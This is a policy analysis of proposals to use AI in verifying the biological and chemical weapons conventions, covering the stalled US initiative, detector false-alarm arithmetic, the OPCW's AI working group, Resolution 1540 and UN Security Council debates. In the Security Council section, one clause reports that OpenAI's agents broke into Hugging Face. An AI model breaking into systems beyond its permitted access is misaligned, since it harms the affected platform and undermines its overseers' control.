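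Officials from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy followed him. According to The Trench, they mostly described uses of AI other than verification, such as threat modelling, tracking pandemics in real time and designing vaccines. The Energy Department's adviser did raise the problem of keeping a system reliable as new tools replace old ones, which matters for verification. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how the United States would prepare AI for verification, show that it worked and maintain confidence in it, the officials sidestepped the questions.

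The proposal had therefore become much more modest in less than three months. AI could realistically help a health ministry complete a form, but that is very different from enforcing a treaty.

### What followed in 2026

Very little seems to have come of the proposal. The United States submitted no paper on the idea to the Working Group's December 2025 session. The report of the annual BWC Meeting of States Parties lists one American paper among 44 but does not give its subject. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley found in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (March 2026) that AI-enabled verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion. By the opening of the Working Group's August 2026 session, the only paper any government had submitted was Iran's, on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

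CBW Events reports that on the first day of that session, the United States spoke about verification only to question the words "legally-binding" in the draft report. The disputed text concerns a proposed group, open to all States Parties, that would work out compliance and verification measures. By the end of the week, delegations had agreed on almost all the topics this group might discuss. The group would be the natural place to discuss an AI system, so a government that wanted one had a good reason to describe it at the session.

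As of 4 December 2026, the American initiative had no known published plan, partner country, budget or pilot. The White House also had few people to work on it. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article from August, reports that a biosecurity team had shrunk from about 30 people under President Biden to a handful, including a part-time RAND employee, two people from the CIA and an Air Force physician. Other departments have specialists, but someone senior would have to coordinate them through years of negotiation.

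### The reports that states already send

Any such system would probably start with the confidence-building measures, the annual reports that BWC States Parties have exchanged since 1987. The current set has six forms:

- Form A: laboratories with the highest level of containment, and national biodefence programmes.
- Form B: unusual outbreaks of disease.
- Form C: policies on publishing biological research.
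- Form E: laws, regulations and other national measures.
- Form F: past offensive and defensive weapons programmes.
- Form G: facilities that produce human vaccines.

(The States Parties dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011.)

Only 60 of the 189 States Parties had reported every year since 2020, according to the secretariat's figures from mid-2025, which Smith and colleagues cite. Another 76 had reported in some of those years. The remaining 53 had sent nothing in that period, and 35 of them had never sent a report. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance. The official who compiles a report needs information from several ministries, including health, agriculture and defence, and may have changed jobs by the following year.

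Many reports are also closed to the public. According to the secretariat's 2025 annual report, cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 states had submitted reports, but 74 of them had restricted access to theirs. That leaves 39 public reports, or about one for every five States Parties. Governments can read one another's restricted reports, so a system run by the treaty's members would have access to far more reports than one run by a university or a company.

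AI could help with these reports without judging the states that submit them. Some reports arrive as scanned documents and others as electronic forms with long free-text annexes. A language model could convert them all to one format, compare them with the previous year's and flag a missing laboratory or a law with the wrong date. A government could run this check privately before sending its report. Smith and colleagues warn that automation may distance officials from the data they submit, so a named person should still be responsible for the contents. As of March 2026, no state was known to have used AI for these reports.

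Even complete reports would leave a lot out. The forms cover vaccine plants but not factories that grow microbes for other products, and they have no questions about AI. A military laboratory that trained a genome-design model might or might not mention it in the description of its biodefence programme. The proposals under discussion would not change this. Russia wants states to report on their military laboratories abroad, the United States wants to use AI to help with the paperwork, and Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests adding a few machine-readable fields. In August 2026 delegations agreed on a passage that balances changes to the forms against other voluntary measures.

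Form A could fairly easily include a question about whether a biodefence programme trains or fine-tunes AI models on pathogen data. States might resist telling rivals about such work, and the answers would not cover private developers. But the answers would at least give diplomats a reason to ask one another about the work.

### Publications, purchases and outbreaks

The system would also need data that governments do not write themselves. The table gives examples of what software might detect in each kind of data, with an innocent explanation for each example.

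| Data | What software might flag | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | A laboratory is missing from this year's form | A new official forgot it |
| Scientific publications | A productive group stops publishing | The group lost its grant or is waiting for a patent |
| Trade and procurement records | A site suddenly buys equipment for work with dangerous pathogens | The site has started a vaccine project |
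| Genetic sequences | A microbe shows signs of engineering | A research laboratory made it for legitimate work |
| Outbreak reports | A disease appears in an unusual place or season | A traveller carried it, or doctors began testing for it |

Several weak signs from one site would deserve more attention than any one alone, and software can search for such combinations across languages and millions of records. Under a proposal in Georgetown Security Studies Review, human analysts would then review what the software flags. If a concern remained, the state would receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing. Other governments would turn to formal consultations under Article V of the treaty only after that.

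However, the software would find much more to flag in countries with open budgets, many scientific papers and good disease surveillance than in secretive states. A naive system could therefore raise most of its alarms about the most open countries. A state could also feed it false information, for instance by having scientists in a weapons programme publish dull papers on a cover topic.

### One breach among 10,000 facilities

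Serious violations are probably rare, which makes even a very accurate detector hard to use. Suppose the world has 10,000 facilities with relevant skills and equipment, and exactly one is breaching the treaty. Suppose also that a detector is right 99% of the time, for innocent and guilty facilities alike.

The detector will very probably flag the guilty facility. But it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,999, which is about 100. The result is a list of roughly 101 facilities, of which one is in breach, so a facility on the list is still about 99% likely to be innocent. (People often expect the opposite, because they confuse the accuracy of the detector with the chance that a particular alarm is real.)

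| Accuracy of the detector | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged facility is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 100 | About 1% |
| 99.9% | About 10 | About 9% |
| 99.99% | About 1 | About 50% |

The detector is still useful because it cuts the search from 10,000 places to about 101. A second detector with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms from 100 to one, but only if its errors were independent of the first detector's. That is unlikely if both use the same publications and trade records, because they will often flag the same laboratories by mistake.

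Someone would then have to visit the site of each alarm. If each visit takes four people one week, 101 visits need 404 person-weeks, or about nine people working full-time for a year. The treaty's small secretariat could not spare that many. The alarms would recur every year, some at the same innocent laboratories, and those laboratories' governments would soon lose patience.

The inspectors would have to work out what the facility is for. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) notes that the BWC defines violations by intent rather than by a fixed list of pathogens or technologies, so finding a dangerous microbe in a fermenter would not be enough to show the facility's purpose. Inspectors could check whether the quantities fit the stated purpose, read laboratory records, interview staff separately and take samples. They might still be unsure when they left, especially if the site had had time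 to clean up.

The 99% figure is also generous. To measure how often a detector catches real violations, its developers would need to test it on many known violations, but only a few are known, such as the Soviet programme. They can measure false alarms more easily. A state that knows which signs the software looks for will also try to avoid them, so the detector could miss a much larger share of violations than tests suggest.

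### A political opening and its limits

The best argument for taking the American offer seriously is political. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, concedes that AI alone will not solve verification and that some experts think true verification may be impossible. But American officials had been lukewarm about the subject for more than two decades, so when the president raised it himself, he gave other governments a chance to pursue it. Fluegel suggests that the United States supply AI tools to poorer countries for biomedical research and their annual reports. This would suit an administration that wants to export American AI, and it would meet some of the demand for cooperation under Article X.

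Russia also responded warmly. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the initiative "brilliant in itself" and suggested that governments negotiate it and write it into international agreements. This was remarkable because Russia had spent years accusing the United States, without proof, of developing biological weapons in Ukraine.

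The warmth did not last long. The annual meeting in December 2025 ended on its first day because the States Parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and The Trench blames Russia for the deadlock. Peskov's idea of a formal agreement also fits badly with the doubts the United States raised in August 2026 about "legally-binding" text. Fluegel warned in early December 2025 that the opportunity could be lost if nobody followed up. A year later it looks nearly lost, although a modest American paper could probably still save it.

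The objections would remain even with more political will. The BWC has no body that could receive an alarm from an AI system, hear the accused state's answer and decide what to do next. Smith and colleagues add that there are no shared standards for choosing the data or testing the model, so its results could deepen disagreement. The most serious difficulty seems to be that governments have not agreed on what happens after an alarm, because without such an agreement even an accurate alarm is of little use.

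Control of the system would also be contentious. Whoever runs it chooses the data, sets the threshold for an alarm and sees the results first. If an American company built it, China would have reason to doubt both an alarm about a Chinese laboratory and a clean result for an American one. Rival governments could each run their own model on the same data and compare the results. That would reduce the need for trust, but they would still have to agree on the data, and some would dispute the results for political reasons.

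Companies have another reason to resist. A system that uses only public information can miss work that leaves few public traces, so its designers will want production records, staff lists and purchase orders. These contain trade secrets, which the United States itself wanted to protect in 2001. A government may also suspect that rivals will use the system for industrial espionage.

Two proposals would test the idea at low cost. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a one-year voluntary pilot using public data and the available annual reports. Organisers would judge it by whether reports became more complete, whether its leads prompted useful exchanges between states, and whether participants found it fair. Cassidy Nelson, in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, proposes a "digital verification exercise" in which states would use AI to search open-source information and trade data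 for a simulated violation. Past trials have mostly been mock inspections of physical sites.

Nelson's exercise would probably be more informative than a pilot on real countries, because the organisers would know where the violations were. They could count missed violations and false alarms, which nobody could do in a real pilot. The simulation would have to include many innocent but odd-looking facilities, or the measured false-alarm rate would be too low.

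### Acquisition paths and bacterial fingerprints

The American initiative has stalled, but researchers have been working on narrower parts of the problem. UNIDIR presented two such projects at its August 2026 side event on practical tools.

VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verifying treaties, and King's College London borrowed acquisition path analysis from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear safeguards analysts use this method to map the plausible ways a state could obtain material for a weapon, and then look for the steps that inspectors are most likely to detect. VERTIC and King's applied it to hypothetical biological weapons programmes, mapping each route from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon. They identified "observables", the traces that each step might leave, and assessed which monitoring and verification measures would detect them.

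The study compared the scenarios with the BWC's existing confidence-building measures and found important gaps in the measures. This is to be expected, since governments designed the forms to build trust, not to catch violators. The study is more useful for showing how detailed an analysis of verification needs to be. Negotiators choosing between more reporting and visits to facilities, for example, need to know how much confidence each adds, how intrusive it is and what it costs. Such an analysis would also help the designers of an AI system, who would otherwise tend to collect whatever data are easiest to get.

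The method is harder to apply to biological weapons than to nuclear ones. A nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and can be accounted for by weight. The path to a biological weapon has fewer bottlenecks, because a microbe can multiply from a tiny sample and much of the equipment has ordinary uses.

Researchers on the VERIBIO project, at the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg, want to monitor a factory process that uses bacteria without revealing the company's confidential details. They use an AI anomaly-detection model to look for deviations from the expected "fingerprint" of the bacterial strain, which could mean that somebody has replaced the declared strain with one that produces a harmful agent.

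This is much more manageable than watching the whole world, because the model has only one process to learn and the company can supply plenty of examples of normal operation. Contamination or an ordinary mutation might also change the fingerprint and set off a false alarm. That could still be embarrassing, but it is easier to resolve because an inspector can take a sample and test it.

VERIBIO's approach partly addresses the objection about trade secrets, because an inspector might need to learn only whether the process matches what the company declared, not the recipe itself. But the research is at an early stage, and the monitoring would work only in factories that had agreed to it. It could not find a secret site, and the BWC does not oblige any company to take part.

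### When a state alleges an attack

The UN Secretary-General's mechanism is the one international procedure for investigating biological weapons, but it applies only after someone claims they have been used. It dates from 1987, when the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical, biological or toxin weapons use. The Security Council endorsed it in 1988.

An investigation begins when a member state reports an alleged attack. The Secretary-General can order one without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it. The Secretary-General chooses a team from the UN's list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The team examines the site, interviews witnesses, doctors and patients, and collects samples for laboratories to analyse. It reports its findings to the Secretary-General, who passes them to the member states. Its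 job is to establish whether someone used such a weapon, not to name the culprit.

The team needs permission from the state it wants to enter. In 2013 Syria let in a team, which confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. The mechanism has not yet investigated an alleged biological attack, which would be harder because a disease can spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack.

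Georgetown Security Studies Review mentions several ways AI could help with verification: satellite images for planning a visit, software that traces purchases and research partnerships, models that estimate how a disease spread, and microbial forensics, the study of a microbe's genome and other traces for clues to its origin. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, has called for investment in AI for microbial forensics, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026).

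The base rate is far higher here than in routine monitoring because investigators have a good reason to look. If they examine only suspicious outbreaks and one in ten of these is deliberate, a test that is right 99% of the time would raise 11 correct alarms for every false one. Among the 10,000 facilities, the same accuracy gave about 100 false alarms for one correct one.

That calculation assumes a level of accuracy that nobody has demonstrated. Developers have few confirmed attacks to learn from, and a model that recognises older methods of genetic engineering could miss a genome designed by AI. Signs of engineering would not prove an attack either, because an engineered microbe can escape from a legitimate laboratory. Investigators would still need samples with a documented history, and several laboratories would have to reach the same result by methods they could explain to a sceptical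 government.

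## The chemical weapons organisation's work on AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, which the BWC lacks. Its 193 States Parties must declare certain chemicals and the factories that make or use them. The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, checks these declarations and visits sites. It also has a standing scientific board and a budget of about $91 million a year. If any treaty body can turn advice about AI into rules or inspections, the OPCW should be able to.

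### Where chemistry meets biology

Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as ricin from castor beans. Because they come from living things but harm the body chemically, both the biological and chemical weapons treaties ban their use as weapons. The chemical treaty names two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, on its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, but its ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a weapon. If someone used a protein-design model to alter a toxin until it matched nothing on the list, it would still be illegal as a weapon under both treaties. But inspectors would be less likely to find it, because routine declarations and visits depend largely on the chemical treaty's lists.

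Living microbes fall under the BWC alone, so OPCW inspectors have no authority to search a laboratory for an AI-designed virus.

AI design tools apply readily to both chemistry and biology, since researchers use similar methods to design drug molecules and proteins. In a note to member states, the OPCW (2025) said that AI is reshaping both synthetic biology and organic chemistry. In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated toxic molecules. The experiment arose from an invitation to a conference of the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory.

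The OPCW's scientists had already worked on the overlap between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. An OPCW (2023) board agenda lists a working group on the analysis of biological toxins. This analysis matters whichever treaty an attacker breaks, because investigators have to identify the toxin first.

### How the scientific board works

*Atoms and Algorithms*, by Clapham, Hotchkiss and Povoden, describes the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as an independent body of 25 experts. Under the treaty, the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, appoints them for their expertise after consulting the States Parties. The States Parties may suggest names. Members serve as individuals and fit the work around their regular jobs, according to *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024).

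Governments still care who gets a place. In November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister asked the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, to support his country's candidate, according to Mehr News' *Iran world’s biggest victim of chemical weapons*.

The Director-General can also set up a temporary working group on a narrower subject, in consultation with the board, and appoint outsiders to it. States do not vote on this. In July 2024, the previous Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that oversees the organisation's work, that he had decided to set up a group on AI. Under the BWC's draft, any government could stop a similar group by objecting.

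A temporary group reports its findings to the board and the Director-General, who passes the board's advice to states with a response. Before the 2023 Review Conference of the chemical weapons treaty, for example, the board's survey of new science and the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) had the same date, nearly three months before the meeting, so governments could read the science and the management's view of it together. Slides the OPCW (2026) released in April describe the AI group as "policy-neutral", with political questions left to the Director-General and states.

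The AI group divided into four subgroups, but the whole group had to agree on every finding and recommendation by consensus. None of its 16 recommendations includes a dissenting note, so governments cannot tell which ones some experts accepted only reluctantly. The BWC's draft handles this better because it would have reports include minority views.

### Conferences and a research challenge

The board discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017. In 2018, it recommended that the board and the OPCW's staff, the Secretariat, keep assessing the technology. The board acted on this recommendation by holding a two-day workshop in June 2022.

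The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April, Arias invited ten outside experts to The Hague for two days. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. In June he spoke at a German government conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a larger conference in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 States Parties, about a quarter of the membership. According to the OPCW programme, a Google DeepMind engineer moderated a session with speakers from IBM, chemistry software companies and universities. AI developers could speak directly to governments at the conference, as they later did at the BWC briefing in Geneva.

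The OPCW also ran a research challenge to find uses of AI that would help it do its own job. The European Union and the United Kingdom paid for it, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*. Four teams worked on their projects during 2025:

- The University of Alberta, in Canada: *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025). The team planned a reference library to help the OPCW recognise unknown chemical warfare agents.
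- The Korea Military Academy: *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025). Organophosphorus compounds include nerve agents and many pesticides, and the data would help teams plan missions in contaminated places.
- TNO, a Dutch research organisation: *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025). "Scheduled" chemicals are those on the treaty's lists. The models might also help investigators trace where a sample came from.
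- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, in the United Kingdom: software that picks out chemical signatures in mass spectrometry data, so that investigators can compare samples of chemical warfare agents.

The teams were due to send the OPCW their final reports by the end of 2025, and the Secretariat would then choose which ideas to pursue. In March 2026 the AI working group recommended work on better detection models, but mentioned the challenge's outcomes only as possible inputs. As of 4 December 2026, no project was known to have produced a tool that inspectors use. Some secrecy is justified because a library of predicted poisons could help people who want to misuse it, but secrecy also makes the challenge hard for outsiders to judge.

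### The working group's report

The working group ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. According to its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its 15 members came from 14 States Parties and included people from the chemical and technology industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the scientific board chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif was vice-chair. The group met twice in the Netherlands and once in Shanghai, held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations. China hosted the Shanghai meeting, and the European Union and the United States helped pay for the group's work. The members also used AI tools and described how in an annex to the report.

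The report came 20 months after Arias's announcement, not much less than the two years a temporary group might need under the BWC's draft. Careful advice therefore seems to take time even when nobody blocks it.

The group's main worry is that AI reduces the need for tacit knowledge in chemistry. Software can now help people plan a synthesis, the series of reactions that makes a chemical. Customers of "cloud laboratories" can send instructions over the internet to robots that do the physical work. The report cites a RAND count of 15 such organisations. An authority that watches for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment may have incomplete information if the buyer is a respectable laboratory working for somebody else.

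The group therefore wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, especially those that do not check their users, and to warn these companies about the risks. It also recommends a list of signs that someone may be misusing AI, such as unusual patterns of queries, for national authorities to use. However, it is mostly the companies that can see the queries, and the OPCW has no power to demand their records. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer may leave no record with any company.

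Other recommendations concern the Secretariat's own work. AI would convert old and new declarations into searchable data, translate them and look for inconsistencies, with an expert approving each record. Inspectors would train in simulated chemical plants and could consult a secure chatbot disconnected from the internet. Staff would also use AI to study chemicals closely related to known warfare agents, to find dangerous gaps in the treaty's lists before somebody exploited them.

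Some of the risk lies outside chemistry. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, a statement to the treaty's annual conference in November 2025, Ghionis (2025) pointed out that people also use AI for communication, transport, planning and logistics. The group's terms of reference covered six technical areas, from synthesis to training, but not logistics. This is a gap, because a chemical weapons programme also has to buy, move and hide things, though the group could not cover everything in one year.

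### No known change to rules or inspections

As of 4 December 2026, the board's advice on AI had led to no known change in the treaty's rules, its declaration forms or the way inspectors work. The OPCW announced the report on 11 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The board was due to meet from 5 to 8 May. Dallafior took over from Arias as Director-General in July, and neither was known to have published a response to the report.

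The group had not asked for new rules. Fifteen of its 16 recommendations are for the OPCW or its Secretariat alone. The last, which would pair countries advanced in AI with those that are not, also requires action by governments. The report acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

The study of related chemicals is the most likely to lead to a new rule. If it revealed a dangerous family of chemicals outside the lists, governments could add them. But the OPCW's members first expanded the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals in 2019, after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and a computer prediction would probably persuade them less than an attack.

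The board's advice can have practical effects. After a working group on education recommended a permanent advisory board on education, the OPCW created one, and its members helped write ethical guidelines for chemists. Earlier advice also informed the methods that laboratories use to analyse samples for the OPCW. Only nine months have passed since the AI report, so it is too early to conclude that it will have no effect.

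A budget shortfall is the more immediate problem. In November 2026 Dallafior told member states that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived, and that all divisions would pause operational activities from 1 December to revise their plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* cites an expert who said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October. If that was still true in November, American arrears made up about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had also used up an €8 million reserve.

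This makes the recommendation to hire data scientists and software engineers hard to carry out. The board had already advised in 2024 that the OPCW needed more expertise in AI and synthetic biology. The OPCW may have to suspend the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria, so it is unlikely to prioritise a chatbot.

### What the BWC could borrow

The BWC could copy the OPCW, whose Director-General chooses a board of 25 experts for their knowledge. Such a board is easier to run than a group with a nominee from each of 189 states, and the person choosing it can make sure that at least one member understands AI. But the BWC has no Director-General, and its member states, which dispute even small points of wording, may not let the head of its secretariat choose their advisers. The UN Secretary-General could do it, but some states would probably object to that too.

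Copying the temporary groups would be even more useful, provided that one person could create them, because a group on genome-design models needs different members from one on toxins. The BWC could also adopt the practice of responding to each report promptly in writing, so that somebody has to say which recommendations they accept. Most advice to the treaty's members has never received such a response.

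Much of the rest depends on the chemical treaty's verification system. Inspectors and verification staff told the AI group what they needed and what would be impractical, and the BWC has nobody who could do the same. Software that checks declarations also works best when states have to submit them and inspectors can follow up odd results on site, and neither is true of the BWC's annual reports.

The OPCW's budget crisis also shows that one large contributor could leave it unable to operate normally by not paying, even though members have a legal duty to pay. The funding that BWC delegations agreed on in February 2026 for their committee of experts has the same weakness. The sums would be far smaller, but a reserve that covers at least a year of meetings would be sensible.

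## The Security Council, the UN's AI panel and reports by developers

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member, while the biological and chemical weapons treaties bind only the states that join them. The resolution requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people and organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority.

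The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose legal duties in response to threats to peace. Chatham House's legal briefing *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this is quicker than making a treaty. It added that the resolution does not authorise force, so its effect depends largely on whether the monitoring committee and supportive governments can get states to carry it out.

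### What states must do

The resolution contains three main duties:

- Give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons.
- Adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them.
- Set up domestic controls to prevent the spread of the weapons, including controls over "related materials". States must account for and secure such items, protect them physically, police their borders and control exports, along with services such as financing and transport.

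The Council introduced each of these with "decides", the word it uses for binding decisions. It used the weaker "calls upon" when it asked states to report within six months on how they were carrying out the resolution, and to draw up control lists (lists of items that need an export licence) when necessary. Nearly all states have since sent at least one report. The reports go to a committee of all 15 Council members. The Council created the committee for no more than two years but has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently in 2022 for another ten years.

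### Do the duties extend to AI models?

The argument that states must already control dangerous AI models depends on the definition of related materials, which includes technology that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons. A model that designs toxins seems to fit this definition. The argument gained some support in 2016, when the Council called on states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account. The Council also encouraged them to control intangible transfers of technology. Sending a file abroad is one such transfer, and so is downloading model weights.

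But the definition also requires that related materials be "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists". The BWC does not mention software. The main multilateral arrangement on biological exports is the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that keeps common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. Its lists cover some software, such as programs for certain DNA synthesisers, but they do not obviously cover a free-standing protein-design model.

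National lists can include AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the closed models trained with the most computing power to the American export control list, which arguably made them "related materials" under the resolution. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, and most biological AI models are far too small to have met its threshold. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The resolution settles little, since a government can remove a model from its list as freely as it added it, and the text leaves open whether one country's list creates duties for another.

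The duty to prohibit assistance is a firmer basis for action on AI because it does not depend on any list. The table applies the resolution to five situations.

| Situation | What Resolution 1540 requires |
|---|---|
| A government agency gives terrorists a model to help them design a weapon | The state must not do this |
| Someone uses a chatbot in an attempt to make a biological weapon | The state must have a law against the attempt and enforce it |
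| A company provides AI services to a customer who is planning an attack | The state must prohibit assistance, but national law decides what the company had to know |
| A company exports model weights that are on its country's control list | The state arguably must secure the weights and control their export |
| A university posts an unlisted biological AI model for anyone to download | No clear duty to prevent it |

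So the resolution probably does not oblige states to control model weights in general, or to make companies test their models and refuse dangerous requests. A government that wants to do these things can still cite the resolution in support. The gap could close without a new vote in the Council. If the Australia Group listed certain biological AI models, a multilateral arrangement would cover them, and the duty to control them would arguably extend to states outside the group. Importing countries that already resent export controls would probably object.

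The committee could settle some of this by publishing an interpretation, but as of 4 December 2026 it had no known position on AI. In a debate on the committee's work, the UAE Mission to the UN warned that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction.

The committee has had trouble with more basic tasks. In the same statement, the Emirati delegation welcomed the adoption of a work programme after two years of stalemate. At a 2025 briefing, delegates again called for an end to a political deadlock over the work programme and vacant expert posts, according to the UN summary. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) noted that the committee still had no chair three days before the annual briefing in March 2026. The committee decides by consensus, so an interpretation that covered AI would need the agreement of the United States, Russia and China.

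### Biology in the Council's AI debates

The full Council has held several meetings on AI, and biology has mostly come up as one danger among several. The United Kingdom convened the first in July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that they could not trust the big technology companies to guarantee the safety of their own systems, according to The Garden Island's *Exec tells UN council big tech can't be trusted with AI safety* (2023). As an example, he said that a system that helps people understand biology may also help them produce a weapon. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a similar meeting in 2024.

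The US position had changed by the debate of 24 September 2025. According to the UN summary, the US representative said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI governance. He also called fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council, is the only speaker in that summary who mentions biological weapons. The presidents and ministers talked more about military AI, cyberattacks and unequal access to the technology.

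The day before, Trump had proposed using AI to verify compliance with the BWC. A government can consistently support this without wanting an international body to oversee AI. In practice, though, the states that relied on such a system would have to agree on how to test its model, which would be a limited form of global AI governance.

A year later, on 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). The speakers included Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into that July. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's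 responsibilities because it makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields more accessible.

Amodei made the most specific proposal on biology. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested that countries build evaluation and verification systems to assess the most capable models and check one another's commitments. Finally, he proposed common standards for testing models and a system for reporting AI incidents that matter to global security. Altman also asked for common standards and for accurate, rapid reporting of incidents, but Xinhua does not report that he discussed biology.

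Amodei's ban would add little if it only repeated the BWC and Resolution 1540, which already cover weapons developed with AI. It would be more useful if it set out what governments must require of developers, such as testing models for dangerous biological abilities before release, but governments would find such requirements much harder to agree on. Anthropic already runs such tests, so a common rule would burden it less than it would burden competitors that do not.

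### American opposition

The United States rejected any global regulator at the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He wanted bodies like the Council to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

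Other governments were more open to the idea. Two days before the Council met, 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies.

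As a permanent member, the United States can veto any resolution that would create an AI regulator. It might accept something closer to Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously. Such a resolution would require each government to pass its own laws against the misuse of AI in biology, and no international body would supervise the companies. This would fit Kratsios's preference for regulation by sovereign states. But the administration also dislikes AI regulation at home, so it could object to being required to legislate, even if Congress wrote the law. No draft of such a resolution was publicly known as of 4 December 2026.

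### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Both cover only non-military AI, which includes a terrorist's use of a commercial chatbot but not a government's secret weapons programme.

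The panel's 40 members come from every region, with no more than two from any country, and serve as individuals. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory. The panel cannot demand data from a company or order anyone to withhold a model.

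The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven broad domains, from economic effects to human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and none is devoted to biology. The report lists biological threats, along with fraud and cyberattacks, as possible misuses of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. According to the report, AI also speeds up drug and vaccine development and is expected to converge with biotechnology.

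Two of its more general findings are relevant to biological risk. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports the first, that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The second is that safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. A health ministry that wants to know whether a new chatbot could help somebody grow a virus will therefore probably have to rely on the developer's system card.

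The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may receive it too late. This is particularly hard to resolve in biology. Conclusive evidence that AI can help people start an epidemic might come only from an actual epidemic, and trials like the one with novices in a laboratory take months while the models keep changing. Governments could act earlier on partial evidence, but if the danger turned out to be small, they would have burdened legitimate researchers for little benefit.

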